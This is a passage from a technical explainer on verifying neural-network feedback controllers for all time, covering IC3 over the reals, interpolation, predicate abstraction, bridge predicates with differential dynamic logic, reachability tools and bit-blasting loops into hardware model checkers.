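With k-induction, the proof for the one-variable loop needs someone to supply the lemma x ≥ 0. IC3, also known as property-directed reachability or PDR, looks for such lemmas itself. It searches for states that lead to unsafe ones and turns each into a lemma that excludes that state and, preferably, many others. *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (Bradley, 2011) introduced the algorithm for systems whose states are rows of bits. Over the reals, the same steps still give valid proofs, but the search may never end.

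### The algorithm on bits

Unlike k-induction, IC3 checks only single steps. It keeps a list of sets F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ, called frames. F₀ is Init, and Fᵢ contains every state that a run can reach in at most i steps, usually with many others. Each frame lies inside the next one and inside Safe, and a step from Fᵢ always ends in Fᵢ₊₁.

After checking that Init and its successors are safe, IC3 sets F₁ = Safe and proceeds as follows:

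1. Search the last frame, Fₖ, for a state s with an unsafe successor. This s is a counterexample to induction.
2. Ask whether any state in Fₖ₋₁ leads to s. If some state t does, block t first, one frame earlier. If the chain of predecessors gets back to Init, it is a real run to an unsafe state.
3. If no state in Fₖ₋₁ leads to s, no run reaches s within k steps. Generalise "not s" to a lemma that excludes more states, and add it to F₁, …, Fₖ.
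4. Once no state in Fₖ has an unsafe successor, add a new frame Fₖ₊₁ = Safe and push the lemmas forward. A lemma moves from Fᵢ to Fᵢ₊₁ if every step from Fᵢ ends in a state that satisfies it.
5. If two neighbouring frames are now equal, stop. A step from Fᵢ ends in Fᵢ₊₁, which is the same set, so Fᵢ is an inductive invariant. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Much of IC3's power comes from generalisation, which shortens a lemma so that it excludes more states. Suppose a state has three bits, every run starts at 000, the first bit never changes, and 111 is unsafe. If 101 can step to 111, the lemma "not 101" excludes one state. IC3 tries to drop bits from the lemma. Dropping the second and third leaves "the first bit is 0", which holds at the start and after every step, and excludes four of the eight states.

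A lemma c doesn't have to be inductive by itself. Init must imply it, and the formula

F ∧ c ∧ Next ∧ ¬c′

must have no solution, where F is the frame before the step and c′ is the lemma about the next state. The lemma x ≥ 0, which is not inductive alone, passes this test when F is Safe.

With finitely many states, IC3 always ends, because each new lemma removes states from a frame.

### Infinitely many states to block

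Over the reals, an SMT solver replaces the SAT solver. In the one-variable loop, F₁ is the interval from −1/2 to 1, and the solver might return x = −0.3, whose successor is −0.6. No state in Init leads to −0.3, so IC3 may add the lemma x ≠ −0.3. The solver can then return −0.31, −0.301 and so on forever.

One remedy is to block the whole preimage, which is the set of states that can reach an unsafe state in one step. To compute it, a tool takes the formula "there is an x′ such that Next(x, x′) and x′ is unsafe" and eliminates x′. Linear real arithmetic has exact procedures for this, which project a set of pairs (x, x′) onto x. Here the preimage inside Safe is −1/2 ≤ x < −1/4, and the lemma is x ≥ −1/4.

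No state in F₁ now has an unsafe successor, so IC3 adds F₂ = Safe. It can't push the lemma forward, because −0.2 satisfies it and steps to −0.4. To block the same preimage in F₂, it must first exclude the states between −1/4 and −1/8 from F₁. Each new frame forces another such correction:

| Frames after F₀ | Lemma in F₁ | Lemma in F₂ | Lemma in F₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x ≥ −1/4 | | |
| 2 | x ≥ −1/8 | x ≥ −1/4 | |
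| 3 | x ≥ −1/16 | x ≥ −1/8 | x ≥ −1/4 |

The bounds approach 0 and never reach it. Every calculation is exact, and IC3 still runs forever on a loop with one neuron.

### Interpolants

A preimage lemma excludes only the states that IC3 has to exclude. Interpolation can produce a better lemma by also using where runs go. Suppose the solver finds that no state in Init leads into the region −1/2 ≤ x < −1/4, which IC3 has to block. It has then shown that x′ cannot both be a successor of Init, which means 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 2/3, and lie in that region. An interpolant is a formula about x′ that follows from the first condition and contradicts the second. Here x′ ≥ c is an interpolant for any c from −1/4 to 0.

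With c = 0, F₁ becomes the interval from 0 to 1. IC3 can push the lemma to F₂, the two frames are then equal, and the proof finishes after one lemma. With c = −1/4, the endless sequence above begins. A tool that always chose the midpoint of the permitted range wouldn't finish either, because the lower ends of its frames would stay negative and no inductive invariant of this loop contains a negative number.

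The solver's proof only partly determines c. When the neuron is off, x′ = 2x, and doubling the constraint x ≥ 0 from Init gives x′ ≥ 0. When it is on, x′ = 1 − x, and x ≤ 1/2 gives x′ ≥ 1/2. An interpolant built from this side of the contradiction is x′ ≥ 0, while one built from the other side is x′ ≥ −1/4, the negation of x′ < −1/4. Both constructions are standard, but only the first interpolant proves the loop safe.

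The proof would still succeed if Init began at 0.1 instead of 0, but one frame later. The first lemma would be x ≥ 0.1, which is too strong to push because the state 1 steps to 0. The lowest successor of the interval from 0.1 to 1 is exactly 0, so the next lemma would be x ≥ 0, which completes the proof.

Generalised PDR, which Hoder and Bjørner added to Z3 in 2012, uses interpolants to generalise lemmas in linear real arithmetic. Its successor in Z3, Spacer, combines interpolants with a form of projection that takes less computation. Given one predecessor, it computes only a part of the preimage around that state. Spacer also stores states already found to be reachable, so it doesn't try to block them. None of this guarantees termination, because unbounded safety is undecidable.

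### Implicit predicate abstraction

Another way to control the lemmas is to build them only from a finite list of predicates, which are conditions such as x ≥ 0 that are true or false of each state. States that agree on every predicate form one abstract state. *IC3 Modulo Theories via Implicit Predicate Abstraction* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2013) starts with the predicates that appear in Init and Safe.

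For the one-variable loop, these are x ≥ −1/2, x ≥ 0, x ≤ 1/2 and x ≤ 1, which divide the line into five regions. The counterexample −0.3 now represents the whole region −1/2 ≤ x < 0. Blocking that region gives the lemma x ≥ 0, which completes the proof.

Ordinary predicate abstraction first works out which regions can step to which others. This can require an enormous number of queries, since n predicates allow up to 2ⁿ regions. The implicit version puts the abstraction into each IC3 query instead:

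F(x) ∧ c(x) ∧ x ~ w ∧ Next(w, w′) ∧ w′ ~ x′ ∧ ¬c(x′)

Here x ~ w means that x and w agree on every predicate. The solver may replace a state with any other in the same region, both before and after the step, so IC3 treats all states in a region alike. The query requires no projection, and the method works for any arithmetic the solver supports, provided there is a way to find new predicates.

Free movement within a region can create false runs. If Init began at 0.1, the list would contain x ≥ 0.1 instead of x ≥ 0, and one region would extend from −1/2 to 0.1. A false run could then step from 0.3 to 0.6, move within its region to 0.95, step to 0.05, move to −0.3 and step to −0.6. The tool unrolls the loop to check whether a real run passes through the same regions. If none does, it adds predicates that rule out the false run and continues, keeping all its lemmas.

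Adding either x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 2/3 to the list of predicates would complete this proof, while adding x ≥ −1/4 would only make the shortest false run one step longer. Cimatti and colleagues prove that IC3 finishes once the list contains enough predicates for a proof, but refinement is not guaranteed to find them.

In their experiments on linear real arithmetic, the method solved 20 more problems than the same group's earlier version of IC3 and was often more than ten times as fast. It handled up to 800 predicates, while methods that compute the abstraction explicitly typically fail at a few dozen. On more than 200 software problems with fixed-width integers, it solved 150, while the best bit-level checker solved 120. So a system with fixed-width arithmetic doesn't have to be checked bit by bit. None of these experiments involved neural controllers.

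### What the network does to each step

The network is part of Next, so every query that involves a step contains the whole network, whether IC3 is searching for a predecessor, shortening a lemma or pushing one. One copy is much better than the k copies in k-induction, but IC3 relies on many fast queries. If each took one second, 10,000 of them would take almost three hours. With implicit abstraction, checking whether an abstract run is real again requires one copy of the network per step.

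Preimages become more complicated too. In the one-variable loop, the states whose successors lie between 0.1 and 0.2 form two separate intervals. The neuron is off in the first, from 0.05 to 0.1, and on in the second, from 0.8 to 0.9. With n undecided neurons, a preimage can have up to 2ⁿ pieces, each with its own predecessors. Projecting around one predecessor at a time avoids computing all the pieces at once, but IC3 may still have to block them one after another.

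With several state variables, there is a further difficulty, which doesn't even need a network. Take a coasting cart with position p and velocity v:

- p′ = p + v
- v′ = v/2

It starts at p = 0 with v between 0 and 0.4, and it must never pass p = 1. The proof needs the lemma p + 2v ≤ 1. A step leaves p + 2v unchanged, and the new position p + v is the average of p and p + 2v, so it can't exceed 1 if neither of them does. But the expression p + 2v appears nowhere in Init, Next or Safe. Exact preimages give the lemmas

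p + v ≤ 1, p + 1.5v ≤ 1, p + 1.75v ≤ 1, …

and the coefficient of v never reaches 2. Predicates that compare only single variables with constants would have to approximate the sloping boundary with a staircase.

An engineer might guess p + 2v from the physics. Such guesses are harder for a trained network, because each of its linear pieces has its own slopes, computed from weights that rarely have simple values. These slopes carry over to the preimages, and a lemma that works for one piece may fail on an adjacent one.

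### Nonlinear plants

If the plant includes products of variables, CAD can still answer every query exactly and project preimages, but it is often too slow to be practical. The simple method for computing interpolants in linear arithmetic also no longer works. In that method, a contradiction is a weighted sum of inequalities, and the part of the sum that comes from one side gives the interpolant. A CAD-based refutation covers the space with cells, and this covering doesn't divide into two sides.

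With sines and exponentials, neither the basic query nor projection has a known exact procedure. A solver such as dReal may return "δ-sat" when no predecessor exists. IC3 can treat this answer as a possible predecessor and try to block it. The lemmas remain valid because each depends on an "unsat" answer, so any completed proof is sound. However, IC3 may spend time on states that cannot lead to a violation, and a chain of predecessors back to Init may not be a real counterexample.

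Implicit abstraction depends less on the missing procedures because it needs only satisfiability queries and a source of predicates. In 2013 Cimatti and colleagues still listed nonlinear arithmetic as future work. One way to apply the method there is incremental linearisation, which runs IC3 on the linear bounds and tightens them after each false counterexample.

### IC3 on neural policies

Only one test of IC3 on complete neural loops seems to have been published as of early December 2026, and IC3 finished none of the loops. In that test, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) compared IC3 with their own method, policy predicate abstraction, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*.

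*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) presents the first version of that method, applied to planning problems instead of physical plants. The state variables are integers with fixed ranges, and the network chooses an action from a list by scoring each one. In one problem, the network stacks blocks and must not leave too many on the table. In another, it solves the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, while avoiding certain tile positions. An action can have several possible outcomes, and the proof covers all of them for any number of steps.

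The method works forwards from the start states to build a map of the abstract states that the policy can reach. For two abstract states A and A′ and an action, a query checks whether A contains a state in which the network chooses the action and the action leads into A′. Each query contains one copy of the network. If the finished map contains no unsafe state, the policy is safe, and the map's abstract states together form an inductive invariant.

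Z3 was too slow for these queries, so Vinzent and colleagues passed them to Marabou, which treats the integers as real numbers. If Marabou returns a solution with a variable at 2.5, the tool tries two cases, one with that variable at most 2 and one with it at least 3. This made the method practical, but people still had to supply the predicates. If they supply too few, each abstract state covers a large region and the network queries take a lot of computation, while too many make the number of abstract states grow rapidly. Bounded model checking did far worse on the same policies. It never got beyond seven steps within the 12-hour limit, except on a small racing game.

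The 2023 version finds the predicates automatically. When the map contains a path to an unsafe state, the tool looks for a concrete run that follows the path and evaluates the network along it. If the network chooses a different action in some state s than the path requires, the map contains the path only because the network chooses the required action in another state, w, that belongs to the same abstract state. The tool then adds predicates that separate s from w, such as "variable 3 is less than 5", and rebuilds the map. It never needs a query with several copies of the network. The process must end because there are only finitely many states.

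The test used 27 policies, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 ReLUs, and a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory per run. For the variant that generally did best, the results were:

| Problem | Policies | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | Longest proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7.0 hours |
| 6 blocks | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1.6 hours |
| 8 blocks | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8.1 hours |
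| 8-puzzle | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11.7 hours |
| Transport | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | none |

Vinzent and colleagues ran IC3 in nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, but IC3 didn't finish on any of the 27. The five other nuXmv algorithms they tested, including k-induction with implicit predicate abstraction, didn't prove any policy safe either. Several of those five found violations, sometimes much faster than the new method.

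This result is weak evidence against IC3 itself. nuXmv received the network as a long list of ordinary constraints, without the bound propagation that makes network verifiers fast, so the solver may have been the bottleneck. The paper also cites the 2012 version of IC3, from before it was combined with implicit abstraction. Still, the result shows that translating a neural loop into a standard model checker's input language and selecting IC3 is not enough, even with 32 neurons in total.

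*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* provides some evidence that the solver is at fault. It applies the same method to policies made of decision trees. General-purpose solvers severely limited problem size there too, but a solver designed for tree ensembles performed much better.

Finding good predicates remains difficult. Vinzent, Wu and colleagues later used Marabou to identify which variables matter to the network's decision and split only on those (*Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, 2023). This sometimes helped, but no variant was clearly best.

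### Safe because it is stuck

A policy can be proved safe merely because it gets stuck before it reaches danger. If the network chooses an action that is impossible in the current state, the run stops. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, let the policy choose only among possible actions, as is common in practice. With this restriction, both of the 8-puzzle policies that the 2023 experiments had proved safe turned out to be unsafe.

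This rule makes each query harder, because whether the network's highest-scoring action is eligible now depends on the state. A straightforward encoding finished only on the smallest problems. Better encodings made the method up to a thousand times faster, but it still solved four fewer block-stacking problems than without the rule.

Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, extend the method to actions with random outcomes and ask how likely a policy is to ever reach an unsafe state. For one policy that stacks four blocks, their tool took about two hours to place this probability between 0.17 and 0.19. It completed 16 of 32 such analyses, while general probabilistic model checkers completed one.

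Continuous variables are still future work in the 2026 paper. Adding them would remove the guarantee of termination, because splitting between individual states can go on forever over the reals, as in the sequence −1/4, −1/8, −1/16 from the one-variable loop.

IC3 might handle more predicates than policy predicate abstraction, which lists every reachable abstract state and in 2023 usually reached its limit at around 80 predicates. IC3 with implicit abstraction doesn't need such a list and handled hundreds of predicates on problems without networks. Its queries about lemmas also contain only one copy of the network, so a specialised verifier could in principle handle them.

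## Splitting the proof between a network verifier and an SMT solver

Checking an invariant should be easier than finding one, but for a neural loop even the check can be too much for a general solver. The difficult condition is the one about steps:

Inv(x) ∧ u = f(x) ∧ Plant(x, u, x′) ⇒ Inv(x′)

Z3 accepts this formula, but the neurons create too many cases for it to search. A network verifier can handle the neurons but has trouble with the plant. Verifiers typically expect separate constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, while an equation such as x′ = x + 0.1u combines the input x with the output u. Zhou and Tripakis also tried to build the plant into the network, but the verifiers they used did not support simple operations such as adding the network's input to its output. The cersyve benchmark shows that this limitation has since eased. Disturbances are still awkward because a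 network gives only one output for each input, so each disturbance must be added as an extra input.

### A bridge between controller and plant

Zhou and Tripakis cut the condition in two with an additional formula, which they call a bridge predicate:

- Inv(x) ∧ u = f(x) ⇒ Bridge(x, u)
- Bridge(x, u) ∧ Plant(x, u, x′) ⇒ Inv(x′)

The first line doesn't involve the plant, so a network verifier can check it. The second contains no neurons, so Z3 can check it. Together they imply the original condition.

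The obvious bridge, a pair of bounds on u, can be too weak. In the one-variable loop with the invariant 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.8, the network's output takes exactly the values from −1.4 to 0. If Z3 is given only this range, it can combine x = 0 with u = −1.4 and get x′ = −1.4, which is outside the invariant. The real network outputs −1.4 only at x = 0.8. Because the range is exact, no other bridge about u alone can do better.

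The bridge therefore has to say which outputs belong to which states. The algorithm of Zhou and Tripakis starts with the whole invariant as one box and asks the network verifier for bounds on u. Z3 then checks whether every combination of a state in the box and a u within the bounds leads back into the invariant. If so, the box is finished. If every combination leads out of the invariant, the invariant is refuted. Otherwise the algorithm halves the box along each dimension and tries again with the pieces. In the example, five splits are enough:

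| Piece of the invariant | Bounds on u | Bounds on x′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | exactly 0 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.2 to 0 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | −0.5 to −0.2 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | −0.8 to −0.5 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | −1.1 to −0.8 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | −1.4 to −1.1 | 0 to 0.5 |

With the original invariant, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, the algorithm never stops, because the state 1 moves to exactly 0, the edge of the invariant. However small w is, the bounds on the last piece, from 1 − w to 1, allow x = 1 − w with u = −2, which gives x′ = −2w, outside the invariant. Zhou and Tripakis prove that a suitable bridge exists for every inductive invariant, but their theorem allows the bridge to contain the entire network again. They acknowledge that their algorithm may keep splitting forever.

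A bridge that relates u to x would need no splits here, because the triangle relaxation of the neuron is enough to prove this invariant. Network verifiers already compute linear bounds on u in terms of x, but the algorithm keeps only constraints on u for each piece.

### Sixty seconds or one

The experiments use a "2D maze", which is really a rectangle without inner walls. An object at position (x, y) must reach a goal without leaving the region 0.22 ≤ x ≤ 0.98, 0.54 ≤ y ≤ 0.98. At each step the network outputs two numbers, and a tenth of each is added to the position. The proposed invariant is a slightly smaller rectangle, 0.25 ≤ x ≤ 0.95 and 0.55 ≤ y ≤ 0.95. All controllers have two layers of ReLUs. For the version without noise, the times were:

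| Neurons | Z3 on the whole formula | Split proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s |
| 2 × 48 | 410 s | 0.5 s |
| 2 × 56 | 1,204 s | 0.4 s |
| 2 × 64 | over 1 hour | 0.8 s |
| 2 × 1,024 | over 1 hour | 1.9 s |

With noise, Z3 alone already timed out on the 2 × 56 network, while the slowest split proof took 5.2 seconds. The time depends more on the number of boxes than on the size of the network. The smallest network needed 12 splits and 49 boxes, and the largest needed 38 splits, or 102 with noise.

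One controller, with 2 × 128 neurons and no noise, failed the check after 2.2 seconds because the algorithm found a box of states from which every step leaves the proposed invariant. The controller may still be safe, and both NNV and JuliaReach verified its first 50 steps. A different invariant might work, but Zhou and Tripakis used the same one for every network, so this controller's safety beyond step 50 is unknown.

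The speed-up is convincing, but the test is easy. The plant has two state variables and is linear except for the noise factor, and its invariant is a hand-chosen box. Each split halves the box in every dimension, which makes four pieces in the maze but 4,096 for a plant with 12 state variables. The network verifier, AutoLiRPA, uses floating-point arithmetic, so the proof depends on its rounding errors being harmless.

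### An invariant from a theorem prover

Box-shaped invariants suit few physical systems. A car's stopping distance, for example, depends on the square of its speed, so the boundary of its largest invariant is a curve. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a method that can handle such invariants. The method also derives the bridge from a proof about the plant instead of computing it from the network.

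Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that contain differential equations. In their method, VerSAILLE, the controller first appears only as a control envelope, which lists the actions permitted in each state. With the theorem prover KeYmaera X, the user proves that the plant stays safe forever, whichever permitted actions the controller chooses. This proof supplies an invariant, and a procedure called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula Permitted(x, u). The network then has to satisfy only

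Inv(x) ∧ u = f(x) ⇒ Permitted(x, u)

Permitted does the job of the bridge. The proof about the plant covers continuous time, so nothing can go wrong unnoticed between two samples, and it remains valid if someone retrains the network. (VerSAILLE treats the network as a function over the reals, though a later extension covers rounding errors.)

Their cruise control example shows what the formulas look like. Let p be the gap to the car ahead, v the rate at which the gap changes, and a the acceleration of the gap. While the car approaches, v is negative. The network chooses a between −100 and 100 at least every 0.1 seconds, and a = 100 is full braking. The invariant is

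p > 0 and v² ≤ 200p

because full braking uses up a distance of v²/200. The controller may always brake fully. Any other choice must leave enough distance to brake 0.1 seconds later,

(v + 0.1a)² < 200·(p + 0.1v + 0.005a)

and must not let the gap close in the meantime. Suppose p = 5 and v = −25. Braking takes 3.125, so the state satisfies the invariant. If the network held the speed constant, the gap would be only 2.5 at the next decision, so a = 0 is forbidden. The network has to choose an a above about 21.6. (The paper's printed model and its printed conditions use opposite signs for a; the formulas here follow the conditions. In metres and seconds, full braking would be ten times gravity, so this is a test case and not a realistic car.)

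### Polynomial constraints on a ReLU network

The squares in these formulas rule out ordinary network verifiers, which accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, which divides the work differently from the bridge method:

1. Enclose each curved constraint between straight pieces.
2. Divide the input space into regions, and collect everything that is forbidden in a region into one linear query.
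3. Have a network verifier, nnenum, list all the parts of each region where the network might choose a forbidden action.
4. On each such part, every neuron is fixed as on or off, so the network is a linear function. Replace it with that function and let Z3 check the original polynomial constraint.

Step 4 makes the method exact. The Z3 query encodes none of the network's neurons and has only one variable per network input. The cruise control example has two inputs, which is few enough for CAD.

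Step 2 prevents a different explosion, in the number of cases. The aircraft formulas described below combine up to 112 distinct conditions with "and" and "or". Expanding one of them fully into separate cases could produce 39 trillion combinations, whereas Mosaic generated 19,000 queries.

### Unsafe cars and aircraft

The larger of the two cruise control networks, with four layers of 64 ReLUs, was unsafe. About 3% of the inputs led to forbidden actions, and a simulated run that passed close to p = 5, v = −25 ended in a crash. Forbidden actions are serious in this model because no later decision can prevent a collision once the car is approaching too fast for its brakes.

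Teuber and colleagues retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds, it still failed only at gaps below 0.08. They propose a separate emergency brake for that region, so the guarantee for an arbitrarily long trip applies to the network and the brake together.

Their tool took 87 seconds to find the errors in the original network and 124 seconds to verify the retrained one. None of the six general solvers they tried could do either. Z3 and its offshoot Z3++ returned "unknown" after 9 to 43 minutes. dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT reached the 12-hour limit, and Mathematica ran out of memory. As in the IC3 experiments, these solvers received the network as an ordinary formula, so the comparison mainly confirms the value of a specialised network verifier.

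The aircraft networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of another aircraft. Each previous advisory has its own network, with six layers of 45 ReLUs. The invariant and the envelope came from an earlier proof about the collision avoidance system ACAS X.

For intruders in level flight, the networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. Listing all the regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network, although the first sometimes appeared within minutes. In one case the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the network's new advisory was to descend at that speed, and the aircraft nearly collided six seconds later.

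The two positive results don't prove the whole system safe. The loop switches to another network whenever the advisory changes, and six of those networks are unsafe. The analysis also left out the advisory "clear of conflict". When both aircraft were climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples even for the two networks with positive results.

In a third experiment, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The airship flew 30,000 steps without a crash, but the verification found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The test flights had missed the dangerous sequences of gusts because they were so rare in the random test wind.

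### When nobody supplies the invariant

Both methods check an invariant that has to be found by other means. Zhou and Tripakis leave finding one to future work. Teuber and colleagues take theirs from the control literature or prove new ones in KeYmaera X. They also mention CESAR, a tool that can synthesise envelopes. Getting invariants this way works for cars and aircraft because engineers have studied their braking distances and climb rates for decades.

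An invariant derived from the plant alone can be too large for a particular network. In the one-variable loop, a controller free to choose any u could keep the state in Safe from every safe state, so the natural envelope covers all of Safe. The network moves the state out of this envelope from x = −0.3, the counterexample to induction given at the beginning, so the check fails although the loop is safe. The missing fact, x ≥ 0, depends on the network's behavior, so it can't be derived from the plant alone.

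One can search for such facts by running IC3, training barrier certificates, or examining the sets that reachability tools already compute.

### What reachability tools can handle

Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, compared five of these tools on 12 benchmarks. Four of the five returned in 2026 for the same benchmarks, and Sasaki and colleagues report almost the same verdicts, with large speed-ups only for JuliaReach. Some of the 2026 results were:

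| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 s | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart with rotating weight, 20 s | 4 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | 12 | 33 s | 58 min | undecided |
| Robot navigation, standard training, 6 s | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | undecided |
| Robot navigation, robust training, 6 s | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
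| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | 4 | undecided | not reported | undecided |

These plants are much harder than the maze because most are nonlinear and the tools enclose the true continuous motion instead of an Euler map. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach do this with Taylor models, which describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the error. The polynomial keeps track of how the variables depend on each other, which plain intervals don't. When the error still grows too fast, the tools split the initial set into pieces. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor.

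Frequent control steps remain a problem. The cart-pole benchmark has 500 in 10 seconds, and only CORA verified it, after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which left less than 3% of the original volume. The controller's training also affects verification time. CORA verified the robustly trained navigation network about 180 times faster than the standard one.

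The fourth tool of 2026, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously instead of once per control period. This changed the verdict for the single pendulum from safe to unsafe with the same network.

Every property in the competition has a time limit, and some make no sense without one. In the cruise control benchmark, the car ahead keeps braking and the equations let its speed fall below zero, so after about 16 seconds it would be driving backwards. Anyone who wanted to prove this loop safe for all time would first have to change the scenario.

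### Turning a reachable set into an invariant

Let R₀ be the initial set, and suppose a tool computes each Rᵢ₊₁ to contain every successor of every state in Rᵢ. If, for some k, the union of R₀, …, Rₖ₋₁ contains Rₖ and lies inside Safe, then that union is an inductive invariant, because a step from any of its sets ends in the next one, and a step from Rₖ₋₁ ends in Rₖ, which the union contains. Beyond computing the sets and checking that they are safe, the proof requires one check that the union contains Rₖ.

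The check can succeed only if the controller contracts the sets faster than the calculation inflates them. Suppose each step brings all states 10% closer to a target, and the calculation adds an error of e. A box of radius r around the target then becomes a box of radius 0.9r + e, which fits inside the old one only if r is at least 10e. The check can therefore fail because the starting box is too small.

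Competition benchmarks usually start from small boxes away from the target, so a proof for all time could have two stages. The first would show that every run starting in a larger box around the target returns to that box without leaving Safe. The second would show that every run from Init enters the larger box without leaving Safe. Both are bounded calculations of the kind the tools already perform.

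However, to stay precise, many tools calculate several steps at once from the same starting set. R₃ may then contain states that no run reaches, and R₄ need not contain their successors, so finding R₁₀ inside R₃ doesn't prove that the loop is safe. R₁₀ has to lie inside a set from which the tool started a fresh calculation, such as R₀. Every block of ten steps then ends where another block can begin, so the loop is safe forever.

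The shape of the sets can also prevent a valid proof. Teuber and colleagues tried to use NNV to prove that no run leaves their cruise control invariant, whose boundary is a parabola, but NNV needs straight boundaries. A straight-sided set that contains the whole invariant also contains states from which a crash is inevitable, so the proof fails immediately. A straight-sided set inside the invariant leaves out the states near the edge, where mistakes are most likely. Using one such inner set, NNV reported that the retrained network was safe for gaps between 2 and 3, but it also reported that the original network, which is known to crash, was safe.

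*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed number of steps between computing sets of states forward from Init and backward from the unsafe states. The loop is safe for that number of steps if the forward sets contain no unsafe states and the last one also contains no state that might reach an unsafe state in the remaining steps. For the largest controller of a simple car model, 47 forward and 3 backward steps took 409 seconds, while 50 forward steps took 2,928 seconds. On the easier cart benchmark, the backward part made the analysis about three times slower. These results, like the same group's earlier comparison, apply to Euler maps.

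FABRIC stops at the time limit, but a backward calculation could also prove safety for all time. If one more step backwards adds no new states, and runs cannot leave the region under analysis, the states outside the backward sets form an inductive invariant. For the one-variable loop, every step backwards adds new states, for the same reason that IC3 runs forever when it blocks exact preimages.

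## Bit-blasting the loop for hardware model checkers

The second approach turns the loop into a circuit for a hardware model checker. Its main attraction is that a backward calculation on a fixed-width grid always ends, because it can add only finitely many states.

### From equations to gates

The first decision is the word length. With f fractional bits, the integer X stands for X/2ᶠ, so a 16-bit word with 8 fractional bits covers −128 to just under 128 in steps of 1/256.

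Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019) describe the usual arithmetic for a quantised network in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* Each neuron multiplies integer inputs by integer weights, adds up the products, shifts the sum f bits to the right, adds the bias and clamps the result between 0 and a fixed maximum. The shift is necessary because the product of two multiples of 1/256 is a multiple of 1/65,536. It drops the extra digits, which rounds the sum down. The sum needs wider words than the inputs. For k products of B-bit numbers, 2B + log₂ k bits are always enough, so 64 products of 16-bit numbers need at most 38 bits.

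The rounding rule can change the verdict. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network whose output, ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂), must be at least 2.7. For the inputs 0.749 and 0.498, the output over the reals is 2.745. With 6 fractional bits, rounding the inputs down gives 47/64 and 31/64, and the output falls to 2.6875, a violation. (The paper prints 2.6867, which is not a multiple of 1/64.) Rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/64 gives 48/64 and 32/64, and the output is 2.75, which meets the requirement.

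The controller model must also handle overflow the way the device does. Some processors wrap around, as bit-vector arithmetic does, while others stop at the largest value. The plant model must never wrap, because a car that passes position 128 doesn't reappear at −128. Its words must therefore be wide enough for any value that one step from a safe state can produce. In *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking of Fixed-Point Digital Controllers*, Bessa, Abreu and colleagues (2014) searched for overflows and limit cycles (oscillations that rounding sustains) in controllers for a ball on a tilting beam.

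The engineer then writes the loop in BTOR2, a common input language for word-level hardware model checkers. With 8 fractional bits, the main part of the one-variable loop looks like this:

```
1 sort bitvec 1
2 sort bitvec 16
3 state 2 x
4 constd 2 3
5 constd 2 256
6 mul 2 3 4       ; 3x
7 sub 2 6 5       ; 3x - 1
8 zero 2
9 sgt 1 7 8       ; is the neuron on?
10 ite 2 9 7 8    ; ReLU(3x - 1)
11 add 2 3 3      ; 2x
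12 sub 2 11 10    ; 2x + u
13 next 2 3 12
```

Each line starts with a number, which later lines use to refer to it. For instance, line 6 multiplies the values from lines 3 and 4 to produce a value of type 2 (a 16-bit word). The number 1 appears as 256, but the weight 3 can stay 3 because it is a whole number, so this neuron needs no shift. A few more lines restrict the first state to Init and mark the unsafe states as "bad".

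Finally, a translator such as btor2aiger expands the words into single bits. Its output format, AIGER, has only two-input AND gates, inverters, and latches that store one bit from one step to the next. An addition becomes a chain of full adders, each of which adds two bits and a carry using seven AND gates. A bit-level checker such as Berkeley's ABC can then search for a run to a bad state or for a proof that none exists.

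### The size of the circuit

Suppose the controller has 4 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and one output. One evaluation takes 4·64 + 64·64 + 64 = 4,416 multiplications. Since the weights are constants, each product is a sum of shifted copies of the input, one for every 1 in the weight's binary form. A typical 16-bit weight has eight ones, so multiplying by it takes seven additions of about 16 full adders each, or 112 full adders. The multiplications need about 495,000 full adders, and adding up the products takes perhaps 150,000 more.

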